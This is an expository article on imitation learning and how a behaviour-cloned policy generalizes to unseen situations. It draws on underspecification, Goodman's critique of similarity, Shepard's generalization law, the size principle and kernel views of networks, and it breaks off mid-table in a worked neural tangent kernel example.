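# Which similarity structure should govern how an imitating agent generalizes

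## Why demonstrations do not settle what to do in new situations

Imitation learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, on demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of the situations a demonstrator faced and the action taken in each. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. Engineers use imitation because showing a task is often much easier than writing a scoring rule that rewards doing it well.

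No set of demonstrations covers every situation an agent will meet. In a situation nobody demonstrated, the agent's action depends on which recorded situations its policy treats as similar to the new one. A similarity measure is any function that measures how alike two situations are for a particular learner. Two learners with the same demonstrations but different similarity measures can take opposite actions in the same new situation.

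### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as the dominant way to learn from a fixed set of recordings, with a history that goes back to self-driving research in the late 1980s. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

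L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded steps, sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the demonstrator's action there, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy π gives to that action. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's action. With natural logarithms, a step adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, and nothing if it is 1. For continuous actions, such as the angles of a robot's joints, engineers often penalise the gap between the predicted and the demonstrated action instead.

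Language models learn from written answers in the same way. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. The prompt and the text so far are the situation, the next token is the action, and the loss is the one above. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) accordingly describes the procedure as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. *Aviary* (2024), which trains language models to carry out scientific tasks, notes that the demonstrations can come from a stronger model instead of a person.

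Low loss does limit how far a cloned policy's reward can fall below the demonstrator's. Suppose the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues showed that, for the loss above, the cloned policy then falls short of the demonstrator's expected total reward by at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the most reward a run can earn. The length of the task enters only through R and |Π|, and enough demonstrations drive the shortfall towards zero. This result shows that, for this loss, an old worry about cloning was too pessimistic. The worry was that a small slip carries the agent into an unfamiliar state, where it slips again, so that the damage grows with the square of the length of the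 task.

But the theorem compares the two policies in the same environment, with starting conditions drawn in the same way. If the robot moves to another kitchen, the bound no longer applies. Researchers call situations unlike those in the training data out of distribution, and the mathematics of cloning gives no general guarantee for them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, says that the model copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good or what to do when no example matches. That is a little too strong, because a network may learn some of the reasons. But when no example matches, it will still produce an output, which the loss does not determine.

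### Many policies fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a robot has two possible actions and faces ten situations that no demonstration covers. There are 1,024 ways to assign actions to those situations, and all of them give the same loss, because the loss is summed only over recorded steps. A real network's architecture, its earlier training and the details of its training procedure make some of these assignments more likely than others. Researchers call this tendency the network's inductive bias.

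This problem is usually called underspecification, a name it got from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Testing a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen therefore does little to show which of those predictors one has.

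D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which relying on the wrong cue improves accuracy on the training data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. An underspecified procedure can fail even when a predictor that uses the right cue would score just as well, because nothing in training favours that predictor. To test for this, they retrained the same system while changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that determines the random elements of training), and compared the resulting models on tests outside the usual data. The models behaved differently in every application they tried, including medical imaging and language processing.

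Newer models still have this problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-transcribing language model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. On held-out audiobook speech, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different set of recordings with a range of accents, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the audiobooks did worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, a technique called dropout.

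Some of that spread comes from Common Voice being harder. Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the variation between seeds by the average error. The result was 1.1% on easy audiobook speech, 4.7% on difficult audiobook speech and 18.6% on Common Voice, so unfamiliarity accounts for most of the rise. The experiment establishes that runs that fit their training data equally well diverge on other data, but which recordings each run treated as alike cannot be inferred from error rates.

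Sometimes the divergence is provably unavoidable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs two physical systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner has too little data to tell which pair it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any learner that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the systems, where small errors grow exponentially.

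Generalizing wrongly can also have worse consequences than a robot falling over. The forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* considers an imitator flexible enough to reproduce the planning behind a person's decisions. The person may plan only over a limited stretch of time, while the imitator may learn to plan the same way without that limit. If the demonstrations never reach the limit, both ways of planning fit them. The post expresses uncertainty about how much this matters and notes that a slightly wrong copy may be harmless. Still, the example shows that two policies can pursue different aims and match on every recorded step.

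### The red mug, the blue bowl and the blue mug

Suppose someone shows a kitchen robot how to grasp a red mug by the handle and a blue bowl by the rim. The robot then encounters a blue mug. If it matches objects by colour, the closest demonstration is the blue bowl, so it reaches for the rim. If it matches them by shape, the closest demonstration is the red mug, so it reaches for the handle.

Both policies reproduce both demonstrations perfectly, so both can have a loss of zero. Colour and shape varied together in everything the robot saw, so the recordings contain no evidence of which one the demonstrator was responding to. The choice between the policies depends on the dimension weights, which are how much a difference in colour and a difference in shape each add to the distance between two objects.

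People watching would reach for the handle because they know what handles are for. *CIVIL* (2025), a method for teaching robot arms, starts from the gap between the human teacher, who knows which features matter to the task, and the robot, whose observations mix those features with irrelevant detail. A network already trained on many pictures of kitchens might well reach for the handle too. If it did, its preference for shape would have come from that earlier training, since the two demonstrations could not have supplied it. The preference would be in the network's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an input internally, or in the way later layers use those numbers.

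A third demonstration, in which the demonstrator grasps a blue mug by its handle, would rule out matching by colour alone. The agent still could not tell from the demonstrations what to do with a blue jug, or with a mug whose handle has snapped off. Each new demonstration rules out some of the policies that fit the earlier ones, but in a setting as varied as a kitchen, many always remain.

Real robots face the same difficulty. *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping* (2025) shows two objects that have similar colour and texture but need different gripper poses. It also shows a third object, of a different category and appearance, that a robot can pick up in much the same way as one of the first two. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot learned from demonstrations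 to handle a cube, but its policy also came to depend on the surroundings. A mild change to the surroundings caused a drastic drop in performance, although only the cube's shape and position should have mattered.

### Goodman's argument

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling things similar is empty until someone names the respect in which they are similar. On this view, a robot told to do what the demonstrator did in the most similar situation must also be told which respects count.

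His most general argument relies on counting. Suppose that two things are more alike the more properties they share, and that belonging to any set of things counts as a property. In a world of n things, any two of them belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² sets. Take a world that holds only the red mug, the blue bowl and the blue mug. The two mugs share two properties, because both belong to the pair they form and to the whole trio. The blue mug and the blue bowl also share two, so the blue mug is as similar to the bowl as to the other mug.

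Goodman argued that the importance of a property shifts with context and interest. This was his answer to the objection that most of these sets are artificial and that only important properties should count. At an airport check-in, a bystander may compare suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, and each will group the same suitcases differently. Goodman called "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled". Naming the respect in which things are similar removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" redundant, because calling two mugs similar in shape just means that they have the same shape.

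Two of his other strictures bear directly on imitation. The first is that we can't predict anything in particular from the principle that the future will resemble the past. Given some measurements on a graph, the next point may continue a straight line through them, but wherever it falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points, so the future will resemble the past whatever happens. This is the same problem as the 1,024 policies, with curves instead of policies. The second is about what counts as repeating an action. A person who has just swatted a fly and is told to "do that again" may fairly ask whether to swat another fly or make the same movement.

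Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, built a robot benchmark around almost exactly this ambiguity. A robot receives a video of a person making tea with a tea bag and must then do the task in its own scene, which differs from the video by one of four degrees:

- The scene is identical, and the robot can copy the motion.
- The tea bag has moved, so a different motion must lead to the same result.
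- There are loose leaves in place of the bag, and only the task of making tea carries over.
- There is no tea at all, only matcha powder, and the robot has to serve the purpose behind the task by mixing instead of steeping.

Nobody tells the robot which case it is in. Across nine models, performance held steady over the first three degrees and dropped sharply at the fourth. On tasks absent from training, every model succeeded less than 13% of the time without further examples. The drop at the fourth degree does not clearly show that the similarity measure was wrong, because a robot that recognises the purpose but cannot stir powder will also fail.

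In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept Goodman's point that things are similar only in particular respects, but deny that those respects are arbitrary. They argue that comparing two things helps determine which respects matter, in ways that psychologists can study. They describe an experiment in which young children saw an object and had to find another like it. The children relied more on shape, and less on size or texture, when the experimenter called the object by a made-up noun, "wug", than when it had no name. In another study, infants aged 10 to 12 months saw cups used as containers. They relied on overall similarity at first, but after experience with how a cup's bottom holds the contents in, they relied on that function instead.

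This reply seems right, but it preserves Goodman's main point that similarity depends on who is comparing and for what purpose. That dependence is regular enough to measure and sometimes to predict. An instruction to act as the demonstrator would in similar situations doesn't specify which similarities count, yet a trained network has to weight them somehow in order to act. When it reaches for the blue mug, it has already given colour and shape some weight, whether or not anyone chose the weights.

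### What it has, what it does and what it should have

Which similarity measure the robot has is a question of fact about its trained network. An engineer might approach it by checking whether the network's embedding of the blue mug is closer to its embedding of the red mug or of the bowl.

Another question is how to predict the robot's behaviour from its similarity measure. Even if we know that the blue mug lies nearer to the red one, the policy might copy the single nearest demonstration, or blend several and close its gripper somewhere between handle and rim. The prediction also depends on how quickly a response fades with distance from a trained case, which psychologists call a generalization gradient. And an embedding may record a feature, such as colour, that the rest of the network hardly uses in choosing an action.

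The last question is which similarity measure the robot ought to have. Inspecting the network cannot answer it, because the right measure can depend on facts that the recordings don't show. Shape seems the obvious one to use for mugs, but if the blue crockery has just been repaired and the glue on its handles is still wet, the robot should match on colour and lift the blue mug by its rim, as the demonstrator lifted the blue bowl. The recordings would be identical with or without the wet glue, since anyone would lift a bowl by its rim.

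## How a learned response spreads to similar cases

In an experiment published in 1956, Guttman and Kalish measured how a learned response fades as the stimulus becomes less like the one used in training. They taught pigeons to peck at a lit disc for food. One group learned with light at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, which looks yellowish green to people. Guttman and Kalish then stopped the food, lit the disc with other wavelengths and counted the pecks at each.

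The birds pecked most at 550 nanometres and less at wavelengths further away. The shape of this decline, called the generalization gradient, differed between birds trained on different wavelengths, so a gap of ten nanometres did not have the same effect in every part of the spectrum. Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958) described the decline as proportional to the difference in wavelength, but that would make the gradient a straight line with the same slope everywhere.

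### Whether a gradient needs earlier comparisons

Lashley and Wade had challenged the idea of a natural gradient in 1946. They argued that a dimension such as pitch does not exist for an animal until the animal has experienced differences along it. On their account, an animal trained with a single tone learns only to respond to sound, and a gradient appears because the animal has compared tones at some point, perhaps during the test. The colour experiment cannot settle this, because a pigeon sees many colours before it enters a laboratory.

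Jenkins and Harrison tested the objection with tones in 1960. For some of their pigeons, a 1000-Hz tone sounded throughout training, and pitch later made little difference to how fast these birds pecked. Other birds received food while the tone sounded and none in silence. *Searching for nothing*, a study of generalization between lengths of time, reports that those birds pecked fast at tones close to 1000 Hz and more slowly as the difference grew. This supports half of what Lashley and Wade claimed, since the tone had to matter before its pitch did. The other half looks too strong, because the second group produced a gradient over pitch without ever having compared one tone with another.

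A later experiment showed that even the comparison with silence was unnecessary for a steep gradient. Pigeons again learned to peck with a 1000-Hz tone on, some at an illuminated key and some in total darkness. The birds with the illuminated key had shallow gradients over pitch, and the birds in the dark had steep ones. The light had apparently kept the tone from gaining control over the pecking.

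An imitating agent may face the same competition between cues. If every demonstration uses a table of the same height, how strongly the policy reacts to a lower table may depend on which other cues it could use during training.

### Recovering a psychological space

The psychologist Roger Shepard suspected that the irregular gradients came from using the wrong ruler. He wanted a map of the stimuli on which distance would predict how far a response spreads, whatever the stimuli were. Psychologists call such a map a psychological space, and Shepard's way of recovering one from responses has four steps:

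1. For every pair of stimuli i and j, measure pᵢⱼ, the probability that a response learned to i also occurs to j.
2. Combine the two directions into one similarity, sᵢⱼ = √(pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ / pᵢᵢpⱼⱼ). The denominator corrects for how reliably each stimulus draws its own response.
3. Search by computer for an arrangement of points, in as few dimensions as possible, in which more similar pairs lie closer together. This is called multidimensional scaling.
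4. Measure the distances between the points and plot the similarities against them.

The third step uses only the order of the similarities. It assumes that the response falls as distance grows, but not how fast, so the shape of the curve in the fourth step comes from the data. With 14 colours there are 91 pairs, and ranking their distances nearly determines the arrangement of the points on a flat map.

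Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-Cognitive Universals*, shows the result for the pigeon data of Guttman and Kalish and for people's ratings of 14 colours. In both cases, the points lie close to an exponential curve:

g(d) = e^(−d/k)

Here g(d) is the strength of the response at distance d from the trained stimulus, as a fraction of its strength at that stimulus, and k is the only parameter Shepard fitted to the data. The response falls by the same fraction with each equal step in distance, to 37% at k, 14% at 2k and 5% at 3k.

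The recovered map can look very different from the physical scale. On the map of human colour ratings, the 14 colours form a circle. Red and violet, at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, lie closer to each other than either does to green. A model in which the response falls steadily with difference in wavelength would wrongly treat red and violet as the least similar pair. The pigeon experiments covered too narrow a range of wavelengths to show whether pigeons' colours also form a circle.

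Shepard reports checks that trace the exponential shape to the data, rather than to his method of deriving both the map and the curve from the same responses. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, Cheng (2000) took the scales from theory instead of recovering them from the bees' responses, and found that generalization over both distance and direction to a landmark followed Shepard's law.

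### Deriving the curve from an unknown region

In 1987 Shepard offered an explanation for the exponential. He started from the idea that animals can often tell that two things differ. A bird that eats one berry and then a slightly darker one may see the difference but guess, in effect, that both belong to the same kind and will have the same consequence. The stimuli that share the consequence form what Shepard called a consequential region of the psychological space. The learner knows one point in the region but not its boundaries.

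Suppose a doctor knows that one healthy patient has a hormone level of 60, on a scale from 0 to 100. Too little or too much of the hormone causes illness, so the healthy levels form a range. The doctor wants to know how likely another level is to be healthy.

Suppose first that the range has a known length s, and that all positions that include 60 are equally likely. The chance that it also includes a level at distance d from 60 is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. A healthy range 40 units long that includes 60 thus has a 75% chance of including 70. Since the doctor does not know the length, the next step is to average over all possible lengths:

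g(d) = ∫ p(s)(1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity

Here p(s) is the probability density of length s, given that the range includes 60. For any one length, the graph of 1 − d/s slopes straight down to zero and then stays flat. Whatever the distribution of lengths, an average of such graphs never gets steeper as d increases, and if the lengths vary, it is steep near the example and shallow further away. If every range had the same length, the gradient would be one straight line down to zero, so the curve depends on uncertainty about size.

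Getting exactly an exponential takes a further assumption. If the doctor knows only the average length μ of such ranges, the distribution that assumes least beyond that average is e^(−s/μ)/μ, which statisticians call the maximum-entropy distribution. Long ranges are more likely than short ones to include the level 60, in proportion to their length. Among the ranges that do include it, the density is therefore s·e^(−s/μ)/μ². Putting this into the average gives:

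g(d) = ∫ (s − d)e^(−s/μ)/μ² ds = e^(−d/μ)

The integral again runs from d to infinity. If healthy ranges average 20 units, a level of 70 has a 0.61 probability of being healthy, and a level of 80 has a 0.37 probability. Shepard found that other reasonable distributions of size give approximately the same curve.

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, built the idea into a small neural network. Its 20 input units stood for 20 stimuli in a row, such as tones of rising pitch, and each hidden unit responded to a range of neighbouring stimuli. When they trained the network to respond to stimulus 10, its response to the others fell exponentially with distance. More training raised the whole curve without changing its shape. The result shows that a very simple learning rule can produce the gradient, since a response learned for one stimulus spreads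 to others through the hidden units they share. It is not independent support for the theory, because Shepard and Kannappan had made the connections weaken exponentially as the ranges widened.

Shepard's derivation also assumes that the regions that matter to an animal are not, on average, stretched in any direction of its psychological space. He argued that evolution would favour such a space, because an animal with a distorted one would generalize too far in some directions and not far enough in others. A neural network has no such history, and whether its internal distances are well proportioned depends on its training.

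Many stimuli, such as sentences or pictures of birds, do not seem to fit on a map, because a position along a few dimensions poorly captures how their parts relate to one another. In *The generalized universal law of generalization*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) extended the law to such cases by measuring distance as the length of the shortest computer program that turns one item's representation into the other's. They proved that, if the response probabilities are computable, the law holds with a probability that approaches one for items drawn at random from arbitrarily complex ones.

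Chater and Vitányi's distance is of little direct use to an engineer, because no algorithm can compute it in general. They also acknowledge that it leaves out purpose. A photograph and its negative are almost identical on this measure, because a very short program swaps black and white. A video of someone tightening a screw is likewise almost identical to the same video run backwards, in which the screw comes loose. They do, however, derive an exponential without Shepard's regions, so an exponential in the pigeon data does not show that animals reason about regions.

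### How exponential the gradient is

Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, reports that in his detailed analyses of how people identify and categorize stimuli, a Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), fitted better than Shepard's exponential. A Gaussian is nearly flat close to the trained stimulus and then falls much faster than an exponential. If both curves fall to 0.37 at distance 1, the response at distance 0.1 is 90% of its full strength under the exponential and 99% under the Gaussian. At distance 3, the figures are 5% and about 0.01%.

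The choice between exponential and Gaussian weights matters when an agent has to combine conflicting demonstrations. Suppose the two nearest demonstrations lie at distances 3 and 4 and show different actions. Exponential weighting gives the nearer one about 2.7 times the weight of the other, so both affect the outcome. Gaussian weighting gives it about 1,100 times the weight, so the agent in effect copies the nearest demonstration.

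Shepard replied that Nosofsky had used stimuli that people easily confuse. Errors in perceiving them would then add noise to the gradient, and such noise is typically Gaussian. Ennis modeled this mathematically by assuming that a stimulus produces a slightly different internal point each time someone sees it. The similarity between any two points decays exponentially with the distance between them, but the similarity between two stimuli is an average over all the points each can produce. When those points are widely spread and the stimuli are close together, the noise hides the exponential decay. Nosofsky called the proposal highly promising, though nobody had yet tested how accurately it fitted data. Fifteen years later, Chater and Vitányi still listed the Gaussian results among the challenges to the law, but they considered Shepard's reply plausible.

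If the reply is right, the exponential should appear when people can easily tell the stimuli apart. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) ran a large test with such stimuli, using three sets of 120 photographs, one each for animals, fruits and vegetables. They took 214,200 ratings of how similar two pictures were from an existing collection, and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. For the new judgments, people read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in another picture was to have it too. The questions about fruits and vegetables had the same form.

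Marjieh and colleagues placed the pictures of each set in a four-dimensional space by multidimensional scaling and fitted several curves to the judgments. The share of the variation that each curve explained was as follows:

| Judgment | Pictures | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.784 |
| Similarity | Fruits | 0.575 | 0.563 | 0.441 |
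| Similarity | Vegetables | 0.645 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Shared enzyme | Animals | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| Shared enzyme | Fruits | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.301 |
| Shared enzyme | Vegetables | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.184 |

An exponential curve fits similarity ratings clearly better than a straight line does. It fits answers to the enzyme question, which is closer to what an imitating agent has to decide, better by only about two percentage points. Noise explains some of the poor fit on the enzyme question, since two random halves of the vegetable judgments correlated at only 0.19.

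The quadratic fits nearly as well as the exponential throughout. It could have curved either way, and it curved upward in all six cases, as Shepard's argument predicts. The data therefore support the general shape of the gradient more firmly than the exact formula. Marjieh and colleagues did not fit a Gaussian, so their study does not settle the dispute with Nosofsky. Their exponential also included a constant that let the curve level off above zero, whereas Shepard's formula falls towards zero. For the enzyme question about vegetables, the curve levelled off at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people gave even very different vegetables a fair chance of sharing the enzyme.

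The wording of the test question can also change the shape of the generalization curve. In *Is Generalization General?*, Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026) taught people about two fictitious minerals, shown as grey rectangles of different shades. One shade went with an outcome or category called "Agog" and the other did not. When people were tested on eight shades, most people's responses kept rising beyond the trained shade towards the end of the scale, as if they had learned a rule such as "the darker, the more likely". The rise was more common when the question made people compare the two possible answers than when it mentioned only one. Such a curve therefore doesn't show that people formed the rule during training, because the test question may have prompted it. Lee and colleagues did not rescale the shades to a psychological space, so their results do not test the exponential directly.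 They also trained people on a contrast between two stimuli, which Shepard's derivation does not cover. Such training can move the strongest response away from the trained stimulus, an effect called peak shift.

Some animals depart from the law more directly. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach a panel of a certain length. They then responded more strongly to longer panels than to shorter ones, and more strongly to a panel twice the trained length than to the trained panel. If their response depended only on distance from the trained length and fell as that distance grew, it would have been strongest at the trained length. Something besides similarity must have contributed, perhaps a general attraction to larger objects.

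### What several examples add

An imitating agent usually has more than one demonstration of an action. The simplest extension of Shepard's law gives each example its own exponential gradient and adds them up. Nosofsky's widely used model of categorization similarly compares a new case with every stored example and adds the similarities. A case near several examples of a category gets a higher total, so further examples tend to widen the range of cases the category covers.

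A Bayesian theory from the cognitive scientists Tenenbaum and Griffiths can give the opposite prediction. Their learner considers every candidate region, weights each by its probability given the examples, and adds up the weights of the regions that include the new case:

p(y is in the region | X) = Σ p(h | X), over all candidate regions h that include y

Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this hypothesis averaging, and the integral over healthy ranges was an instance of it. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(h | X), where X stands for the examples, is proportional to p(h) times p(X | h). Here p(h) is the probability of the region h before any examples, and p(X | h) is the probability of seeing these examples if h is the true region. p(X | h) depends on how the examples were generated.

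Suppose the doctor tests people as they walk into a clinic, and three turn out to be healthy. The same people would have walked in whatever the healthy range was, so their levels show only that the range includes those three points. Every range that includes all three levels therefore gets p(X | h) = 1. This is weak sampling, which Shepard assumed in his derivation.

Now suppose that a colleague picks three patients at random from among the healthy, which is called strong sampling. A wide range could have produced many other readings, so it gives less probability to the ones that came up. Each reading has density 1/|h|, where |h| is the length of the range, and n independent readings have density 1/|h|ⁿ. The result is what Tenenbaum and Griffiths call the size principle, by which smaller regions consistent with the examples gain weight over larger ones, and gain more with every example. Three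 readings that fit both ranges favor one 10 units long over one 20 units long by a factor of 8, and eight readings favor it by a factor of 256.

The sampling assumption affects generalization even from a single example. If lengths follow the maximum-entropy distribution with mean μ, the probability of generalizing to a case at distance μ from the example is 0.37 under weak sampling and 0.15 under strong sampling.

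For several readings, the calculation has a simple answer. Let r be the span between the lowest and highest reading, and suppose that the healthy range extends u below the lowest and v above the highest. Its length is r + u + v. Suppose also that, before seeing any patients, the doctor gives ranges a density proportional to 1/length, which favours no particular scale. After n readings, the weight of a range is proportional to (r + u + v)^(−(n+1)). Integrating over every u from zero up leaves a weight proportional to (r + v)^(−n) for the upper side. Integrating this over v from d up and dividing by the integral from zero up gives the probability that the range extends at least d beyond the highest reading:

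P = 1/(1 + d/r)^(n−1)

The formula needs at least two different readings, because a single one has no span. It gives these probabilities that a hormone level of 70 is healthy:

| Healthy readings | Number, n | Span, r | Probability that 70 is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 30 | 3 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 60, 57, 52 | 3 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 60, 58, 59 | 3 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 60, 52 | 2 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 60, 52, 57, 55 | 4 | 8 | 0.09 |
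| 60, 52, 57, 55, 58, 55, 53, 56 | 8 | 8 | 0.003 |

The highest reading is 60 in every row, so a rule based only on the nearest example would give 70 the same probability each time. More widely spread readings raise the probability, and more readings within the same span lower it. Under weak sampling, with Shepard's exponential distribution of lengths, the probability of extending a distance d beyond the highest reading is e^(−d/μ), regardless of the number of readings or their spread.

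People's behaviour does not always follow the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, call the case for giving it the status of a law "far from conclusive". Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendrickson and colleagues in which people saw either 4 or 12 examples of a category, with the same kind of stimuli throughout. Seeing 12 made people generalize less far when they learned only that category, as the size principle predicts, but further when they also learned a second one, as the model that adds up similarities predicts. Deciding whether something belongs to a category seems to be a different problem from deciding which of two categories it belongs to.

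A cloned policy usually faces the second problem because it has to output some action, so its demonstrated actions compete in most new situations. Showing the handle grasp more often may then extend it to objects that would otherwise have received the rim grasp. Repetition would be more likely to narrow the response in an agent that could also decline to act.

### Demonstrations that a teacher chose

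Suppose a teacher shows a robot how to grasp a mug at three positions spread over 10 cm of a shelf. If the teacher chose the positions at random from all those where the grasp works, the formula gives a probability of 0.25 that it also works 10 cm past the end of that range. Eight demonstrations within the same 10 cm reduce the probability to 0.008, while three spread over 30 cm raise it to 0.56. A few widely spaced demonstrations therefore justify extending the grasp much further than many closely spaced ones.

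But real teachers rarely choose positions at random. A teacher who always puts the mug in the same place for convenience has shown nothing about where the grasp stops working. A robot that applied the size principle would become more cautious with every repetition, for no good reason. Weak sampling describes that teacher better. A careful teacher might instead demonstrate the two ends of the usable stretch to mark its limits. The robot should then not go past them at all, although the formula would still allow some extension. The recorded positions could be the same in all three cases, so the robot would need to know how the teacher chose them.

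Behaviour cloning doesn't account for this, because its loss has no term like 1/|h|ⁿ to favour the smallest region that fits the demonstrations. Repeating a demonstration only gives its own position more weight in training. Any change in how far the network extends the grasp would come from its inductive bias, and might not match what the teacher meant.

Goodman's point also applies to the size principle, because its results depend on which regions the learner considers. If 60, 30 and 50 are healthy hormone levels, they suggest a range, so 47 is a better guess than 80 for another healthy level. If a mathematics teacher gives the same numbers as examples of a concept, 80 is the better guess because it is a multiple of ten. The rule for weighing the examples is the same in both cases, but one learner considers ranges and the other considers arithmetical properties.

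When examples vary along more than one dimension, the principle applies to each dimension separately. Suppose healthy patients differ widely in one hormone and hardly at all in another. The learner should accept new levels well outside the observed range of the first hormone, but only slightly outside that of the second. People generalized this way when they estimated the healthy levels of two biochemical compounds. Similarly, if a teacher moves the same mug all over the shelf, the robot has reason to extend the grasp to new positions but very little reason to extend it to new shapes.

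## The similarity measure inside a cloned policy

In some imitating agents, an engineer writes the similarity measure as a formula. A nearest-neighbour policy, for example, stores every demonstrated situation with its action. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and repeats that action. Suppose the engineer's formula adds 1 to the distance between two objects if their colours differ and 2 if their shapes differ. The blue mug is then at distance 1 from the red mug and 2 from the blue bowl, so the robot repeats the action demonstrated on the red mug and reaches for the handle.

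Kernel regression blends the stored actions instead of picking one:

π(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)aᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and aᵢ are the i-th stored situation and action, and the kernel k(x, xᵢ) is the weight of that case in the new situation x. If the kernel is Shepard's exponential, e^(−d), the red mug gets a weight of 0.37 and the blue bowl 0.14, or 73% and 27% of the total. If the handle needs a wrist angle of 0° and the rim 90°, the robot turns its wrist to 24° and may grip neither. In another version, the policy's output is the plain sum Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), and the engineer fits the coefficients αᵢ so that the sum reproduces the demonstrated actions.

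Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, avoid most of the blending problem by building an action in steps. Their policy starts from a random action a and moves it repeatedly towards an average of the stored actions, in which case i has a weight proportional to:

exp(−‖a − Gaᵢ‖²/2σ² − ‖z − zᵢ‖²/2h²)

The first term gives more weight to stored actions close to the half-built one. The second term is a Gaussian kernel, with a width h set by the engineer, on the distance between the features of the current situation, z, and those of the stored situation, zᵢ. Over the steps, the noise level σ shrinks towards zero and the scaling factor G rises to 1, so the policy settles on one stored action or a blend of similar ones. Diffusion policies, a popular kind of robot policy, build actions the same way, but use a trained neural network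 in place of the formula.

The formula took half a second to prepare, while a network took more than four hours to train. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, the formula succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 14% for a form of nearest-neighbour policy and about 90% for trained diffusion networks. On a task with a can, it succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with at least 96% for the networks, perhaps because the can's starting position varied more. Mishra and Manchester conclude that the bottleneck is measuring how close a situation is to the demonstrations.

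### How one training step spreads

A cloned neural network's similarity measure comes from how training changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The network contains no explicit formula for similarity, and it no longer has access to the demonstrations after training.

Let f(x) be the network's output in situation x, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient, the list of how fast that output changes as each parameter changes. Suppose the loss on example i is half the squared error, ½(aᵢ − f(xᵢ))². One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the parameters θ by:

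Δθ = η(aᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ)

If the step is small, the output in any other situation x changes by the inner product of Δθ with the gradient there. An inner product multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. This gives:

Δf(x) ≈ η(aᵢ − f(xᵢ))K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

K is called the neural tangent kernel. Two situations are alike for the network to the extent that their outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. This is why the response spread in Shepard and Kannappan's small network. The same derivation holds for the usual cloning loss, with the log-probability of an action in place of f(x).

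A network with four parameters is enough to show the effect. Let s be +1 for a mug and −1 for a bowl, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The first layer multiplies these by q₁ and q₂, which gives the embedding (q₁s, q₂c). The second layer multiplies the embedding's two numbers by p₁ and p₂ and adds them:

f = p₁q₁s + p₂q₂c

A positive output means the handle and a negative one the rim. Working out the gradients gives:

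K(x, x′) = (q₁² + p₁²)ss′ + (q₂² + p₂²)cc′

The two brackets are the dimension weights for shape and colour. Suppose that q₁ starts at 1, q₂ at 0.5 and both p's at 0, so that every output is zero. The network then takes one step, with η = 0.2, on a red mug that the demonstrator grasped by the handle (a target of +1):

| Object | K with the red mug | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 1.25 | +0.25 |
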